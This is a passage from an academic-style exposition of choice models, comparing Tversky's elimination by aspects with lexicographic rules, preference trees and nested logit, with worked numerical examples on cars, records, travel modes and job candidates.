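Popular accounts usually describe a simpler procedure. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe someone looking for a flat who decides which aspect matters most, say the commute, and drops every flat more than 30 minutes away. The person then does the same with rent, the number of bedrooms and whether the landlord allows dogs. Payne, Bettman and Johnson programmed a similar rule for a computer simulation in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986). It starts with the attribute with the highest weight, drops the options below a cutoff, and moves on to the attribute with the next highest weight. Payne and his colleagues considered this rule closer to Tversky's original than those in earlier simulations that had ignored the importance of attributes.

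It is closer in that respect, but it leaves out the random selection of aspects. In Tversky's model, an important aspect is more likely to come first, but doesn't always. In *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007) acknowledge this difference but follow several earlier papers in using "elimination by aspects" for the version with a fixed order, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which model a paper uses.

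If the order of the tests and the cutoffs are fixed, a person always makes the same choice from the same menu, apart from ties. Fixed tests therefore can't explain why people switch in repeated choices. They also rule out the reversal in the car example, because they rank all possible options from best to worst, and an option that comes first among three must also beat each of the other two when paired with it.

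Another problem with a fixed order is that its predictions depend on how the modeller lists the aspects. If the shared luxury features of the two cars count as one test, with a weight of 13, that test comes first and I always wins. If quality (10) and style (3) are separate tests, economy (12) comes first and F always wins. Tversky's model gives the same probabilities either way.

*Heuristic Choice Models* describes lexicographic choice as also having a fixed order, but the person takes the best option on the most important dimension and looks at the next dimension only to break a tie. If price comes first, a room at 70 dollars beats one at 71, however good the more expensive room is. A cutoff of 80 dollars would keep both rooms.

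In Tversky's model, the order in which aspects are selected approaches a fixed order as their weights become more unequal. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the heaviest aspect is selected first only 53 percent of the time, and all four are selected in order of weight only 20 percent of the time. If each weight is a hundred times the next, all four are selected in order of weight 97 percent of the time.

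### Weighing all the features together

A person could also use the weighted additive rule that Payne and colleagues describe, scoring each option on every attribute, multiplying each score by the attribute's importance and choosing the option with the highest total. Psychologists call this rule compensatory because a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. In the car example, leaving out the features all three cars share, the totals are 14 for L, 15 for I and 12 for F, so the person always picks I. If the person instead chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to these totals, the choices follow the fitted logit rule from the earlier table.

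Elimination by aspects is noncompensatory on any one occasion. If a buyer starts with a luxury feature, F is eliminated, no matter how cheap it is to run. But over many occasions, extra strengths raise an option's chances. If F's economy features weighed 16 instead of 12, a buyer would choose it from the three cars half the time, but would still eliminate it whenever they started with a luxury feature. The probabilities therefore reflect a trade-off between luxury and economy that the buyer never makes in any single choice.

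Adding up weights doesn't guarantee that aspects can compensate for one another, either. Yee and colleagues point out that if each weight is half the one before (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), all the later aspects together can never outweigh an earlier one, so the sum ranks options exactly as a fixed lexicographic order would. They therefore call an additive rule compensatory only if its weights are even enough for less important aspects to make up for the lack of an important one.

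Evidence on which rules people use is mixed. Yee and colleagues report a 2004 analysis of camera choices in which Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 58 percent of participants screened the cameras on one feature, 33 percent screened them on two, and only 8 percent weighed all the features together. In an experiment by Bröder with 40 participants, the choices of 28 percent fitted a noncompensatory rule, but those of the other 72 percent were too unclear to classify.

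People also change their approach to suit the problem. Payne and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on shortcuts as the number of options grows. In their simulation, several shortcuts picked better options than full weighing when time was short, partly because a quick rule is closer to finished when time runs out. No single shortcut did well in every setting. A person choosing among 30 flats might therefore eliminate them one aspect at a time, then weigh everything once only two or three are left. Thaler and Sunstein's account allows for this switch, but Tversky's model applies the same procedure down to the last pair.

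## What elimination by aspects rules out

Elimination by aspects rules out many patterns of choice among three options, whatever the aspects are, because their weights can't be negative. Counting parameters alone gives no reason to expect this. Three options can have six kinds of useful aspect, and only the ratios of the weights matter, so the model has five free parameters. There are also five independent choice probabilities to fit, one for each pair and two for the full menu.

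Tversky derived two such conditions in 1972, regularity and moderate stochastic transitivity, and he and Shmuel Sattath added the multiplicative inequality in 1976. As Batley and Daly note, a researcher can check all three against choice frequencies without estimating anything. A failed prediction therefore can't be blamed on an incorrect list of aspects.

Moderate transitivity concerns only choices between pairs. Elimination by aspects satisfies this condition because the model is the same as Restle's rule when there are two options. The other two conditions relate choices from menus of different sizes.

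### Regularity

Regularity means that adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there:

P(x, A) ≥ P(x, B) whenever B contains every option in A

In the car example, buyers choose the Lexus over the Ford with probability .54 and over the Infiniti with probability .33, but they choose it from all three cars with probability only .19.

The proof uses Tversky's idea of a state of mind, in which the order of the aspects is fixed. Given that order, one option outlasts another if it has the first aspect on which they differ. Comparing every pair in this way ranks all the options, and the person picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. If option x ranks highest on a large menu, it also ranks highest on any smaller menu drawn from it that includes x. Every state of mind in which the person picks x from the large menu therefore also leads them to pick x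 from the small one, so x's probability on the small menu is at least as high.

Regularity also restricts the probabilities of choices between two options. *On the Multiplicative Inequality* (McCausland and Marley, 2024) gives the example of someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 1/4. Under regularity, each option could be chosen from all three with probability at most 1/4, so the probabilities would sum to at most 3/4 instead of 1.

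He and Natenzon consider the condition reasonable for a population of consumers with fixed rankings, but less so for one person whose choices vary. Experimenters have found violations when the added option is clearly worse than one already on the menu. Elimination by aspects cannot reproduce these violations with any choice of aspects or weights.

### Random utility without comparing utilities

The same argument shows that elimination by aspects is a random utility model. Each state of mind gives a ranking of the options, and any ranking can be written as a set of utilities, so the person chooses as if they were maximising a utility that varies between occasions. But they only test aspects and never work out what an option is worth overall.

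Tversky's proof extended the procedure to the rejected options, sorting them until every option was ranked. Batley and Daly point out that this would work for any model that yields a complete ranking, so it shows little about elimination by aspects in particular. The proof also does not specify how the utilities are distributed. Kohli and Jedidi supplied a distribution in 2015, with a three-step derivation.

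1. Each aspect has a utility equal to the logarithm of its weight plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, as the errors of whole options do in the logit rule. The person draws them once per choice.
2. The person ranks the aspects by these utilities. Each order then has the same probability as if the person had drawn the aspects one at a time by weight.
3. The person eliminates options in that order, as in one of Tversky's states of mind.

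Kohli and Jedidi illustrate this with Debreu's record albums, two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. The aspects are "Beethoven", "Debussy" and a distinguishing feature for each Beethoven recording, such as its orchestra. Suppose each composer has a weight of 4 and each orchestra a weight of 1. The 24 possible orders of the four aspects fall into five groups, and all the orders in a group eliminate the same albums by the same tests.

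| Orders in the group | Number of orders | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beethoven" first, orchestra A before orchestra B | 3 | 4/10 × 1/2 = .2 | recording A |
| "Beethoven" first, orchestra B before orchestra A | 3 | 4/10 × 1/2 = .2 | recording B |
| "Debussy" first | 6 | 4/10 = .4 | Debussy |
| Orchestra A first | 6 | 1/10 = .1 | recording A |
| Orchestra B first | 6 | 1/10 = .1 | recording B |

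Each Beethoven recording gets .3 in total and the Debussy gets .4, as in Tversky's recursive formula. Kohli and Jedidi prove that the two methods agree for any list of aspects. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore holds for aspects in this model, since the relative chances of selecting two useful aspects don't depend on which others are available. The model abandons this independence only for options.

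They also show how to assign utilities to the albums. An album gets 1/2 for having the top-ranked aspect, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and 1/16 for the fourth. If the order is "Beethoven", "Debussy", orchestra A, orchestra B, then recording A has a utility of 10/16, recording B has 9/16 and the Debussy has 4/16. If the order is orchestra A, "Debussy", orchestra B, "Beethoven", the utilities are 9/16, 3/16 and 4/16. Moving "Beethoven" up the ranking raises the utility of both Beethoven recordings. This is how the model produces the correlation between similar options that the logit rule lacks, even though the utilities of the aspects are independent.

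### The multiplicative inequality

The multiplicative inequality applies to any two menus A and B that both contain x:

P(x, A∪B) ≥ P(x, A) × P(x, B)

Elimination by aspects requires that P(x; A∪B) ≥ P(x; A) × P(x; B), where A∪B is the menu containing every option from A and B. If a customer picks soup over curry with probability 0.6 and soup over salad with probability 0.7, they must pick soup from all three at least 42 percent of the time. McCausland and Marley interpret the right-hand side as the probability of choosing x twice in independent trials, once from each menu.

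The inequality is fairly easy to derive when the aspect utilities are independent. Raising the utility of one of x's aspects can help x against a rival that lacks it, and never hurts x against any rival. Lowering the utility of an aspect that x lacks has the same effect. So any change in these utilities that helps x beat the options in A either helps it against the options in B or makes no difference there. By a standard theorem of probability, two events that depend in this way on independent quantities cannot be negatively correlated. The chance that x beats everything in both menus is therefore at least the product of its chances of beating everything in each menu. This argument requires the aspect utilities to be independent, but they don't have to follow the Gumbel distribution.

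Regularity sets an upper limit on a choice probability and the multiplicative inequality sets a lower one. McCausland and Marley work through a case in which x beats y with probability 2/3, y beats z with probability 2/3, and z beats x with probability 1/3. When all three are on the menu, the limits are as follows.

| Option | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 2/3 |
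| y | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | 1/3 |
| z | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 1/3 |

Equal shares of 1/3 satisfy regularity but violate the inequality because x's share is too small. With shares of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, the inequality holds, but y's share is too large for regularity. Shares of 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5 satisfy both conditions.

Where an option falls between its limits depends on how similar it is to the others. In the car example, the limits and the model's probabilities are:

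| Car | Lower limit | Elimination by aspects | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus | .18 | .19 | .33 |
| Infiniti | .37 | .38 | .56 |
| Ford | .21 | .43 | .44 |

The two luxury cars are close to their lower limits. Whether the Lexus beats the Ford depends mostly on how luxury ranks against economy, but whether it beats the Infiniti depends on its own style features. The two wins are nearly independent, so the chance of both is close to the product of their separate chances. The Ford is close to its upper limit because the states of mind in which it beats one luxury car are mostly the same as those in which it beats the other.

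The multiplicative inequality is a weak test on its own. The lower limits in McCausland and Marley's case add up to 7/9, which leaves 2/9 for the three options to divide in any way. That remainder is the probability that three independent choices, one from each pair, would form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. The more likely a cycle is, the less the inequality restricts the choice from all three. If someone always made those three choices, every lower limit would be zero. McCausland and Marley prove that pair probabilities alone can never violate the inequality, and they recommend testing it together with regularity or a condition on pairs.

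### Three candidates and two jobs

In 1974, Ruth Corbin and A. A. J. Marley described a reasonable way of choosing that breaks the inequality. A researcher has three candidates and one position, which is equally likely to be for a graduate student or a research assistant. The candidates rank x, y, z as students and z, y, x as assistants.

Candidate y beats x when the job is for an assistant and beats z when it is for a student, so y wins each pair half the time. The inequality requires the researcher to choose y from all three at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time. But y is not the best candidate for either job, so the researcher never chooses y from all three. The example satisfies the other two conditions. Every pair probability is one half, which moderate transitivity allows, and each job gives a fixed ranking, so regularity holds. In *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*, Manzini and Mariotti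 (2016) study random utility models like this one, in which utility depends on only two states, and list regularity among the models' defining properties.

To try to reproduce the example with aspects, suppose that x and y are acceptable as students and x is also excellent as a student, while y and z are acceptable as assistants and z is also excellent as an assistant. If these four aspects have equal weights, every pair is evenly matched, as it should be. But when all three candidates are available, elimination by aspects gives y a probability of 1/4. The researcher might first select "acceptable as a student", which eliminates z, and then "acceptable as an assistant", which eliminates x. Candidate y then wins by meeting a standard for each job, although there is only one job to fill.

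The model fails here because the job changes the importance of several aspects together. When "excellent as a student" matters, so does "acceptable as a student", and neither assistant aspect matters. Independent aspect utilities can't represent this. The same problem could arise whenever one circumstance affects many aspects, such as when a diner sometimes eats alone and sometimes with small children. A modeller who knows the circumstance can use separate weights for each case. Corbin and Marley's solution, as Kohli and Jedidi describe it, was a more general random utility model that doesn't have to satisfy the inequality.

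McCausland and Marley argue that such cases may be widespread. They consider options with a natural order, such as low, medium and high government spending, and people whose preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. With three levels, nobody ranks medium last, which leaves four possible rankings. If these are equally common, medium beats each of the other levels with probability 3/4, so the inequality requires that at least 9/16 of choices from all three go to medium, but only half do. McCausland and Marley show that the inequality fails whenever all the single-peaked rankings occur and no others do.

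Their spending example could describe either one person or a population, and the difference matters for testing. If regularity holds for every member of a group, it also holds for the group's pooled choices, but the multiplicative inequality can fail for pooled choices even when every member satisfies it. Suppose one employer hires only students and another hires only assistants. Each has a fixed ranking and so satisfies the inequality, but their pooled choices match those of Corbin and Marley's researcher, which violate it. A violation in pooled data is therefore no evidence that any individual departs from elimination by aspects.

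### Why passing all three conditions is not enough

Choices that break any of the three conditions can't come from a single elimination-by-aspects model. Batley and Daly point out that choices can also meet all three conditions and still not fit the model.

McCausland and Marley's three-option case can be used to demonstrate this. In that case x beats y, y beats z and x beats z, all with probability 2/3. Under Restle's rule, a probability of 2/3 means that the difference in total weight between two options is one third of the distance between them. The difference between x and z is the sum of the differences from x to y and from y to z, so the distances must add up in the same way:

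d(x, z) = d(x, y) + d(y, z)

An aspect that only y has would add to both distances on the right and not to the one on the left. So would an aspect that x and z share but y lacks. Neither kind can exist here, which leaves four weights. Write a for the weight of what y and z share, and b for the weight of what only z has. The pair probabilities then require a weight of 2a for x's own aspects and 2b for what x and y share. Since y has no aspects of its own, it can win from all three only by surviving a shared aspect and then winning the remaining pair:

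P(y, {x, y, z}) = [2b × 1/3 + a × 2/3] / (3a + 3b) = 2/9

The answer is 2/9 whatever a and b are. But the shares of 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5 considered earlier satisfied regularity and the multiplicative inequality, and the pairs satisfy moderate transitivity. A population with fixed rankings could produce those shares too. No elimination-by-aspects model can, because they give y 3/10. (These pairs are at the very edge of what moderate transitivity allows, so the weights have unusually little freedom.)

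The conditions are also not unique to elimination by aspects. Batley and Daly note that nested logit, in which a person maximises utility and options in the same group have correlated errors, satisfies all three. Regularity holds because nested logit is a random utility model, and moderate transitivity holds because it belongs to the moderate utility family, as He and Natenzon show.

To check the multiplicative inequality, suppose x and y are in one nest and z is outside it. The probability of choosing x from all three is the probability that the nest beats z times the probability that x beats y. The nest is at least as attractive as x alone, so it beats z at least as often as x would, and the inequality holds for x. The same reasoning applies to y. For z, the nest is at most as attractive as x and y would be together if their errors were independent, as in ordinary logit. The inequality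 holds for z under ordinary logit, and z's share is at least as large with the nest, so it holds here too.

Choice frequencies that pass all three tests could therefore come from people who eliminate options or from people who weigh them up. Batley and Daly add that a single data set could contain both kinds of people, or people who narrow the menu by elimination and then maximise utility over the remaining options.

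## Preference trees and nested logit

Elimination by aspects lets any group of options share an aspect. The model is hard to apply because the number of possible groups, and therefore of weights, grows very fast with the size of the menu. In 1979 Tversky and Sattath proposed a more manageable version, the preference tree, in which the shared aspects form a hierarchy. Economists had meanwhile developed the nested logit, which has the same kind of diagram but starts from utilities with correlated errors. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the two models are equivalent. They are equivalent for any single menu, but usually not once the menu changes.

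### Aspects as links

In a preference tree, each link is an aspect, the length of the link is the aspect's weight, and the options sit at the tips. An option has exactly the aspects on the path from the root to its tip. Suppose a traveller can take the train, the bus or the plane. The root splits into a link for ground travel (length 2) and a link for the plane (length 4). The ground link then splits into links for the train (length 3) and the bus (length 1). The total weight of the aspects is therefore 5 for the train, 3 for the bus and 4 for the plane.

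A list of aspects fits on a tree only if no two shared aspects partly overlap. In *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, Hauser (1986) sorts cars into Japanese and American, and then by maker. He notes that American-built Hondas would break this tree if buyers thought of them as American, because "Honda" would then appear on both branches. Televisions that come as consoles or portables, each in colour or in black and white, don't form a tree either. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012) relaxes the requirement with a machine learning method that infers features from choices and treats those that break the tree as unlikely rather than impossible.

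### Two ways through the tree

A person could also choose by walking down the tree. At each fork they pick a branch with probability proportional to the total length of its links, until they reach a tip. Tversky and Sattath called this the hierarchical elimination model. In the example, the ground branch has a total length of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and the plane has 4, so the traveller goes by ground with probability .6. At the next fork they pick the train with probability 3/4. The overall probabilities are therefore .45 for the train, .15 for the bus and .40 for the plane.

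Elimination by aspects reaches the same figures by another route.

| First aspect selected | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | .2 | The plane is out; the train then wins with probability 3/4 and the bus with 1/4 |
| The train's own | .3 | The train wins |
| The bus's own | .1 | The bus wins |
| The plane's own | .4 | The plane wins |

The train gets .3 + .2 × 3/4 = .45 and the bus gets .1 + .2 × 1/4 = .15. Tversky and Sattath proved that the two procedures agree on every tree. In this example, selecting any aspect on the ground branch eliminates the plane, so the probability of going by ground is that branch's share of the total length, just as it is for someone walking down the tree. If the selected aspect is "ground" itself, the traveller draws again with only the train and the bus left. If it lies further along the branch, it belongs to the train with probability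 3/4. Either way, the train and the bus split the ground travellers three to one, as they would if there were no plane. The same reasoning applies at every later fork.

The ratio of the train's probability to the bus's is therefore the same with or without the plane, but the ratio of the train's probability to the plane's depends on whether the bus is available. As with the luxury cars, adding an option reduces the probability of the similar option more. Adding the bus lowers the train's probability by .11 and the plane's by only .04.

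Researchers can test whether paired choices fit a tree without estimating any weights. Tversky and Sattath's trinary condition concerns two options on one branch and a third outside it. If people prefer the train to the bus, the odds of train over bus must be greater than the ratio of their separate odds against the plane. In the example, the direct odds are 3 to 1. Against the plane, the train has odds of 5 to 4 and the bus 3 to 4, a ratio of only 5 to 3, because "ground" helps both of them and so makes the difference between them matter less. Under logit the two figures would be equal. According to Batley and Daly, Tversky and Sattath asserted that this condition and a similar one for four options are together necessary and sufficient for paired choices to fit a tree.

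Since the two procedures give the same probabilities, people's choices can't show which one they use. Tversky and Sattath thought the procedure would depend on the decision. When people pick a restaurant or a film, nothing fixes the order in which they consider its features. They called this free access to the aspects, and it makes random elimination more plausible. Someone who decides between train and plane before looking at a timetable has sequential access, which suits working down the tree. Hauser suggests that researchers could tell the two procedures apart by asking people to think aloud or by timing their decisions.

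### Imposing an order

Sometimes another party decides the order. A booking site might ask travellers whether they want the train before showing anything else, or a salesperson might compare a copier with just one rival. Hauser calls such a constraint an agenda. Under a top-down agenda, the person must choose a group first and then an option within it. Under a bottom-up agenda, the person must choose a winner from each group and then choose among the winners, as in a sports tournament.

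To analyse top-down agendas, Hauser follows Tversky and Sattath in assuming that a group's probability is the sum of its members' ordinary probabilities. In the travel example, asking "ground or air?" first then changes nothing, but asking "train, or something else?" first raises the bus's probability from .15 to .24. The bus and the plane together have a probability of .55, and once the train is eliminated, "ground" belongs to the bus alone, so the bus beats the plane with probability 3/7. Tversky and Sattath showed that a top-down agenda leaves the choices unchanged if it is compatible with the tree, meaning that some more detailed tree contains the groupings of both. Hauser extended this result to sets of options that combine features in every possible way, as the televisions do, and proved that in any other case an agenda will change the choices unless the weights happen to cancel out.

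An incompatible agenda can have a very large effect. In Hauser's numerical example, applied here to the televisions, "console" has a weight of .251, "portable" .249, "colour" .499 and "black and white" .001. When all four sets are on offer, a buyer chooses the black-and-white portable about once in a thousand times, because it almost always loses to the colour portable. Suppose a shop pairs it with the colour console and makes the buyer choose between pairs first. The buyer picks that pair half the time, nearly always because of the colour console. Within the pair, the black-and-white portable wins a quarter of the time, almost always because the buyer selects on "portable", so its overall probability rises from .001 to .125.

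Logit is the only rule that no top-down agenda can affect, so any effect of a top-down agenda is evidence against logit. Bottom-up agendas can change the outcome under both logit and preference trees. If the traveller first chooses between the train and the bus and then compares the winner with the plane, the plane's probability rises from .40 to .48, even though the grouping matches the tree, because the plane now competes with one ground option instead of two. All these results describe people who eliminate by aspects and accept the agenda. Hauser notes that an advertiser can suggest a comparison but can't make anyone follow it.

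### The nested logit formula

Nested logit sorts the options into groups called nests. Each option x has a strength v(x), and V(N) is the total strength of the options in nest N that are on the menu. If x belongs to N, then

P(x, A) = [V(N)^μ / (the sum of V(M)^μ over every nest M on the menu)] × [v(x) / V(N)]

The left factor is the probability of choosing the nest, and the right factor is the probability of choosing x within it. The nest parameter μ can differ between nests and usually lies between 0 and 1. When μ = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary logit. The lower μ is, the more strongly the errors of options in the same nest are correlated, and the less an extra option adds to the nest. Here v(x) = exp(u(x)/μ), where u(x) is the utility of x.

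A nested logit can reproduce the travel example. Suppose the train has a strength of 27 and the bus 9, with μ = 1/2, and the plane's nest has a value of 4. The ground nest then has a value of 6, the square root of 36, and the train's share of that nest is three quarters, so the probabilities are again .45, .15 and .40. This match shows little, because even plain logit (μ = 1) can fit any single menu.

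### How far the equivalence goes

Tversky and Sattath thought the two models were close but distinct. In 1981 the economist Daniel McFadden compared the models' predictions for three options, given the same paired choices, and judged them practically indistinguishable. Batley and Daly later argued that the models are exactly equivalent for three options, and that larger trees can be matched as well. In 2017 Kohli and Jedidi proved that for a tree with any number of levels there is a nested logit with the same choice probabilities, and vice versa. They worked up from the tips of the tree, setting the parameters so that each branch has the same probability in both models.

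Their proof covers one fixed menu. In the travel example, the nested logit with μ = 1/2 also matches the tree's probability of 3/7 for choosing the bus over the plane. But it gives the train a probability of .565 against the plane, while the tree gives .556. No other value of μ can match all three sets of probabilities, because matching the full menu and the bus–plane pair already requires μ = 1/2. Batley and Daly claimed that the match extends to pairs. They treat a pair as the full menu with one option's weight reduced to zero, but in their conversion the utility of the nest depends on its options' weights, so it changes when an option is removed. They remove this dependence by rescaling the tree's weights, which preserves the probabilities on the full menu but not on the pairs.

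A preference tree and a nested logit can give the same values to one and two identical copies of an option but different values to three or more. Suppose one copy has a value of 1 in both models and μ = 1/2. Two copies then have a combined value of √2, or 1.41, in the nested logit. A tree can match both values if the copies share a link of length .59 and each has its own link of length .41. A third copy raises the total to 1.83 in the tree but to √3, or 1.73, in the nested logit. Against an outside option with a value of 1, the three copies together get 64.6 percent of choices in the tree and 63.4 percent in the nested logit. An experimenter would need more than ten thousand choices from that menu to tell those percentages apart reliably. With ten copies, the difference is easy to see, because the total is 4.73 in the tree and 3.16 in the nested logit.

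In a preference tree, the value of a branch grows linearly as options are added, whereas in nested logit the value of a nest grows as a power of its total strength. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, identify this as the only point on which such models differ. They start from the textbook account of nested logit, in which IIA holds between options in the same nest and other nests don't affect the ratio between two nests. They prove that these properties describe a much wider family, in which the value of a nest can depend on its contents in any way. Two-level trees also belong to this family, so the textbook properties can't distinguish them from nested logit. Kovach and Tserenjigmid also call elimination by aspects and nested logit disjoint, which is too strong, because both include ordinary logit and the two models agree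 on every menu drawn from two identical copies and one other option.

A nest parameter above 1 has no counterpart in a preference tree. It would make two copies of an option worth more than twice as much as one, so their shared link would need a negative length. Researchers sometimes estimate such values, as Kenneth Train, McFadden and Moshe Ben-Akiva did in a 1987 study of telephone service. Some models with these values violate regularity, which every preference tree satisfies.

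### Options in more than one nest

A colour console belongs with both the other colour set and the other console, so it doesn't fit in a single nest. Cross-nested logit lets it belong partly to each of several nests, for example half to a colour nest and half to a console nest. Its choice probability is then the sum of its chances of being chosen through each nest. Batley and Daly deny that this kind of model is equivalent to elimination by aspects, while Kohli and Jedidi assert that it is a special case.

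Batley and Daly represent elimination by aspects as a network in which each step adds one aspect to those the person has already selected. They then look for a cross-nested model that gives the same probability as elimination by aspects at each step. They find one when the network is a tree. When paths in the network rejoin, their conversion makes the utility of one option depend on the features of others, so the result is not a proper random utility model.

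Kohli and Jedidi go in the opposite direction, from a cross-nested logit to a tree. They replace each option with partial copies, one for each nest it belongs to. The nests then don't overlap, so the copies form an ordinary nested logit, which the theorem converts into a tree. But this tree eliminates copies rather than whole options. Someone who selects "colour" drops the copy of the colour console in the console nest, so "console" can no longer separate the two colour sets, whereas in Tversky's procedure it could be the next test.

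So the two pairs of authors mean different things by equivalence, and Kohli and Jedidi's version holds only for a fixed menu. Kovach and Tserenjigmid cite a proof that cross-nested logits, even with the usual limits on their parameters, can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely. One such model is Corbin and Marley's researcher, who never picks the compromise candidate from all three, although elimination by aspects requires that choice to have a probability of at least 1/4. Cross-nested logit therefore can't be a special case of elimination by aspects across menus. But elimination by aspects is itself a random utility model, so Batley and Daly can't deny that some cross-nested logit will approximate it closely, though the nests may look nothing like its aspects. Kovach and Tserenjigmid themselves prove that without limits on its parameters, a cross-nested logit can fit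 any set of choice probabilities. A good fit is therefore evidence for the model only if the modeler had an independent reason for the nests and parameter limits.

### Screening first, then comparing

The trees so far have fixed weights, so they are hard to use for predicting what would happen if the train got faster. Kohli and Jedidi's extended elimination by aspects addresses this by giving each option one aspect of its own, whose weight is the exponential of the option's overall utility. That utility is a weighted sum of covariates such as cost and travel time, so within it a low price can make up for a long journey. Shared aspects such as "ground" have separate weights.

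At each step the person selects an aspect, then drops the options that lack it if it is shared, or chooses the option it belongs to if it is unique. When no shared aspect distinguishes among the remaining options, the choice among them is an ordinary logit on overall utility. The model therefore describes someone who narrows the options and then compares those that remain, but the amount of narrowing varies from one occasion to the next and can be zero. In the travel example, if a faster service doubles the weight of the train's own aspect from 3 to 6, the train's probability rises from .45 to .59. The bus loses about a third of its riders and the plane just under a quarter.

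Kohli and Jedidi tried the model on data from 210 non-business travellers who went between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne by plane, train, bus or car. Their tree first separates the plane from ground transport, then the bus from the train and car. Without covariates, the tree and the nested logit fitted the data equally well, with a log-likelihood of −283.76. This agreement doesn't test the theorem, because any model, including plain logit, that reproduces the four overall shares has the same log-likelihood.

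They then added travel cost, time in the vehicle, waiting time, household income and party size. They fitted each model to a random 90 percent of the travellers, predicted the choices of the rest, and repeated this a hundred times.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Correct predictions, fitted sample | Correct predictions, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | −174.22 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
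| Nested logit | 11 | −169.11 | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Extended tree | 11 | −150.74 | 81.3% | 81.6% |

The extended tree clearly did best, with no more parameters than the nested logit, but the comparison has some weaknesses. Kohli and Jedidi used likelihood tests to choose the branches, apparently on the same travellers, so the holdout samples were not entirely independent of the choice of tree. The nested logit also fitted better when the initial grouping was public against private transport, but they rejected that version because its nest parameters exceeded 1.

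Nearly all of the tree's advantage comes from the aspect "ground". Adding it to logit improved the likelihood-ratio statistic by 45.7, and splitting off the bus increased the improvement only to 47.0. The estimated chance that a traveller would begin by screening for "train or car" was about one in 77,000. The weight of "ground" stays the same however slow the train, bus and car are, so it gives ground travel a minimum appeal on long journeys that nested logit doesn't provide. This feature of the formula could explain the better predictions, whether or not travellers choose by eliminating options.

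Kohli and Jedidi's estimates imply that 44 percent of choices are made after screening for "ground" and that the other 56 percent are direct picks from the full menu. But by Tversky and Sattath's theorem, travellers who chose by moving down the same tree would produce identical data without ever picking the train, bus or car directly. Kohli and Jedidi accept that fit alone can't show which process people use.

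The choice of model greatly affects forecasts. Logit predicts that making train journeys 10 percent shorter would raise the train's share by 3.0 percentage points from a base of 30 percent, and nested logit predicts a rise of 3.6 points. The extended tree predicts a rise of 8.4 points, 5.1 of them from the car.

The tree had a much smaller advantage in a larger data set. In *Hierarchical Elimination-by-Aspects and Nested Logit Models of Stated Preferences for Alternative-Fuel Vehicles*, Batley and Toner (2003) analysed 1,509 hypothetical choices among a conventional car, an alternative-fuel car and a compromise between them. They let the weight of the shared aspect depend on one attribute at a time, to represent buyers who screen by a threshold such as a maximum price. Their best tree grouped the compromise with the alternative-fuel car and used price as the screening attribute. The geometric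 mean of the probabilities it assigned to the chosen cars was 54.4 percent, compared with 53.8 percent under logit. Part of this gain may be luck, because they tried eight attributes on each of three trees.

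## Near-duplicates: what each model predicts

Two options are near-duplicates if they share almost all their aspect weight, like the two Beethoven recordings that Debreu used alongside a Debussy recording in his objection to the logit rule. In the better-known bus version (Blavatskyy, 2023), a traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus that is otherwise the same as the blue one becomes available. The red bus should take half of the blue bus's riders and none of the car's, but under logit it takes the same fraction from both.

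### Two recordings, then ten

Suppose the aspects "Debussy" and "Beethoven" each have a weight of 1, and the features unique to each Beethoven recording, such as its conductor, have a weight of 0.05. If the logit rule uses total weights as values, Debussy has a value of 1 and each Beethoven recording has a value of 1.05. When the choice is between Debussy and one Beethoven recording, elimination by aspects and the logit rule both give Debussy a probability of 1/2.05, or about .49.

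Suppose the shop stocks one Debussy recording and n Beethoven recordings, where n is at least 2. Under elimination by aspects, the useful tests are "Debussy", "Beethoven" and the n sets of private features. A buyer takes the Debussy only if they select "Debussy" first, because any other test eliminates it. Under logit, each recording adds its whole value to the total.

- Elimination by aspects: P(Debussy) = 1/(1 + 1 + 0.05n)
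- Logit: P(Debussy) = 1/(1 + 1.05n)

With two Beethoven recordings, the probability of choosing Debussy is .48 under elimination by aspects and .32 under logit. With ten, it is .40 and .09. The formulas differ only in that elimination by aspects counts the aspect "Beethoven" once, however many recordings share it, while logit counts it once for each recording.

In this example, elimination by aspects also violates order independence. When only one recording is available, buyers choose it slightly more often than the Debussy, .51 to .49. When both are available, elimination by aspects predicts .26 for each recording and .48 for the Debussy, so the Debussy becomes the most likely choice. Logit keeps each recording slightly ahead of the Debussy, .34 to .32.

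Under elimination by aspects, the Debussy still loses share as near-duplicates are added, because their small private aspects add up. It takes 42 recordings to halve Debussy's original share (logit needs only three), and with a hundred the share is down to .14. This decline makes sense if the private aspects are real attractions. Some customers come in for a particular conductor, and a shop with a hundred conductors will attract more of them. But if the 0.05 represents something like a lucky shelf position, the decline is an artefact. That is a drawback of the earlier suggestion to give every option a small private aspect so that people can sometimes miss a small improvement.

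The drift also depends on how the recordings differ, because new features lower the probability of choosing the Debussy, but new combinations of existing features don't. Suppose there are sixteen recordings, one for each combination of four yes-or-no decisions about how to play the symphony, such as whether to take the repeats. The eight possible outcomes are aspects, each with a weight of 0.0125. Every recording has four of them, so its features beyond "Beethoven" still weigh 0.05. But the eight aspects together weigh only 0.1, so the probability of choosing the Debussy is 1/2.1 = .48, the same as with two recordings. If each of the sixteen recordings instead had private features weighing 0.05, the probability would be .36.

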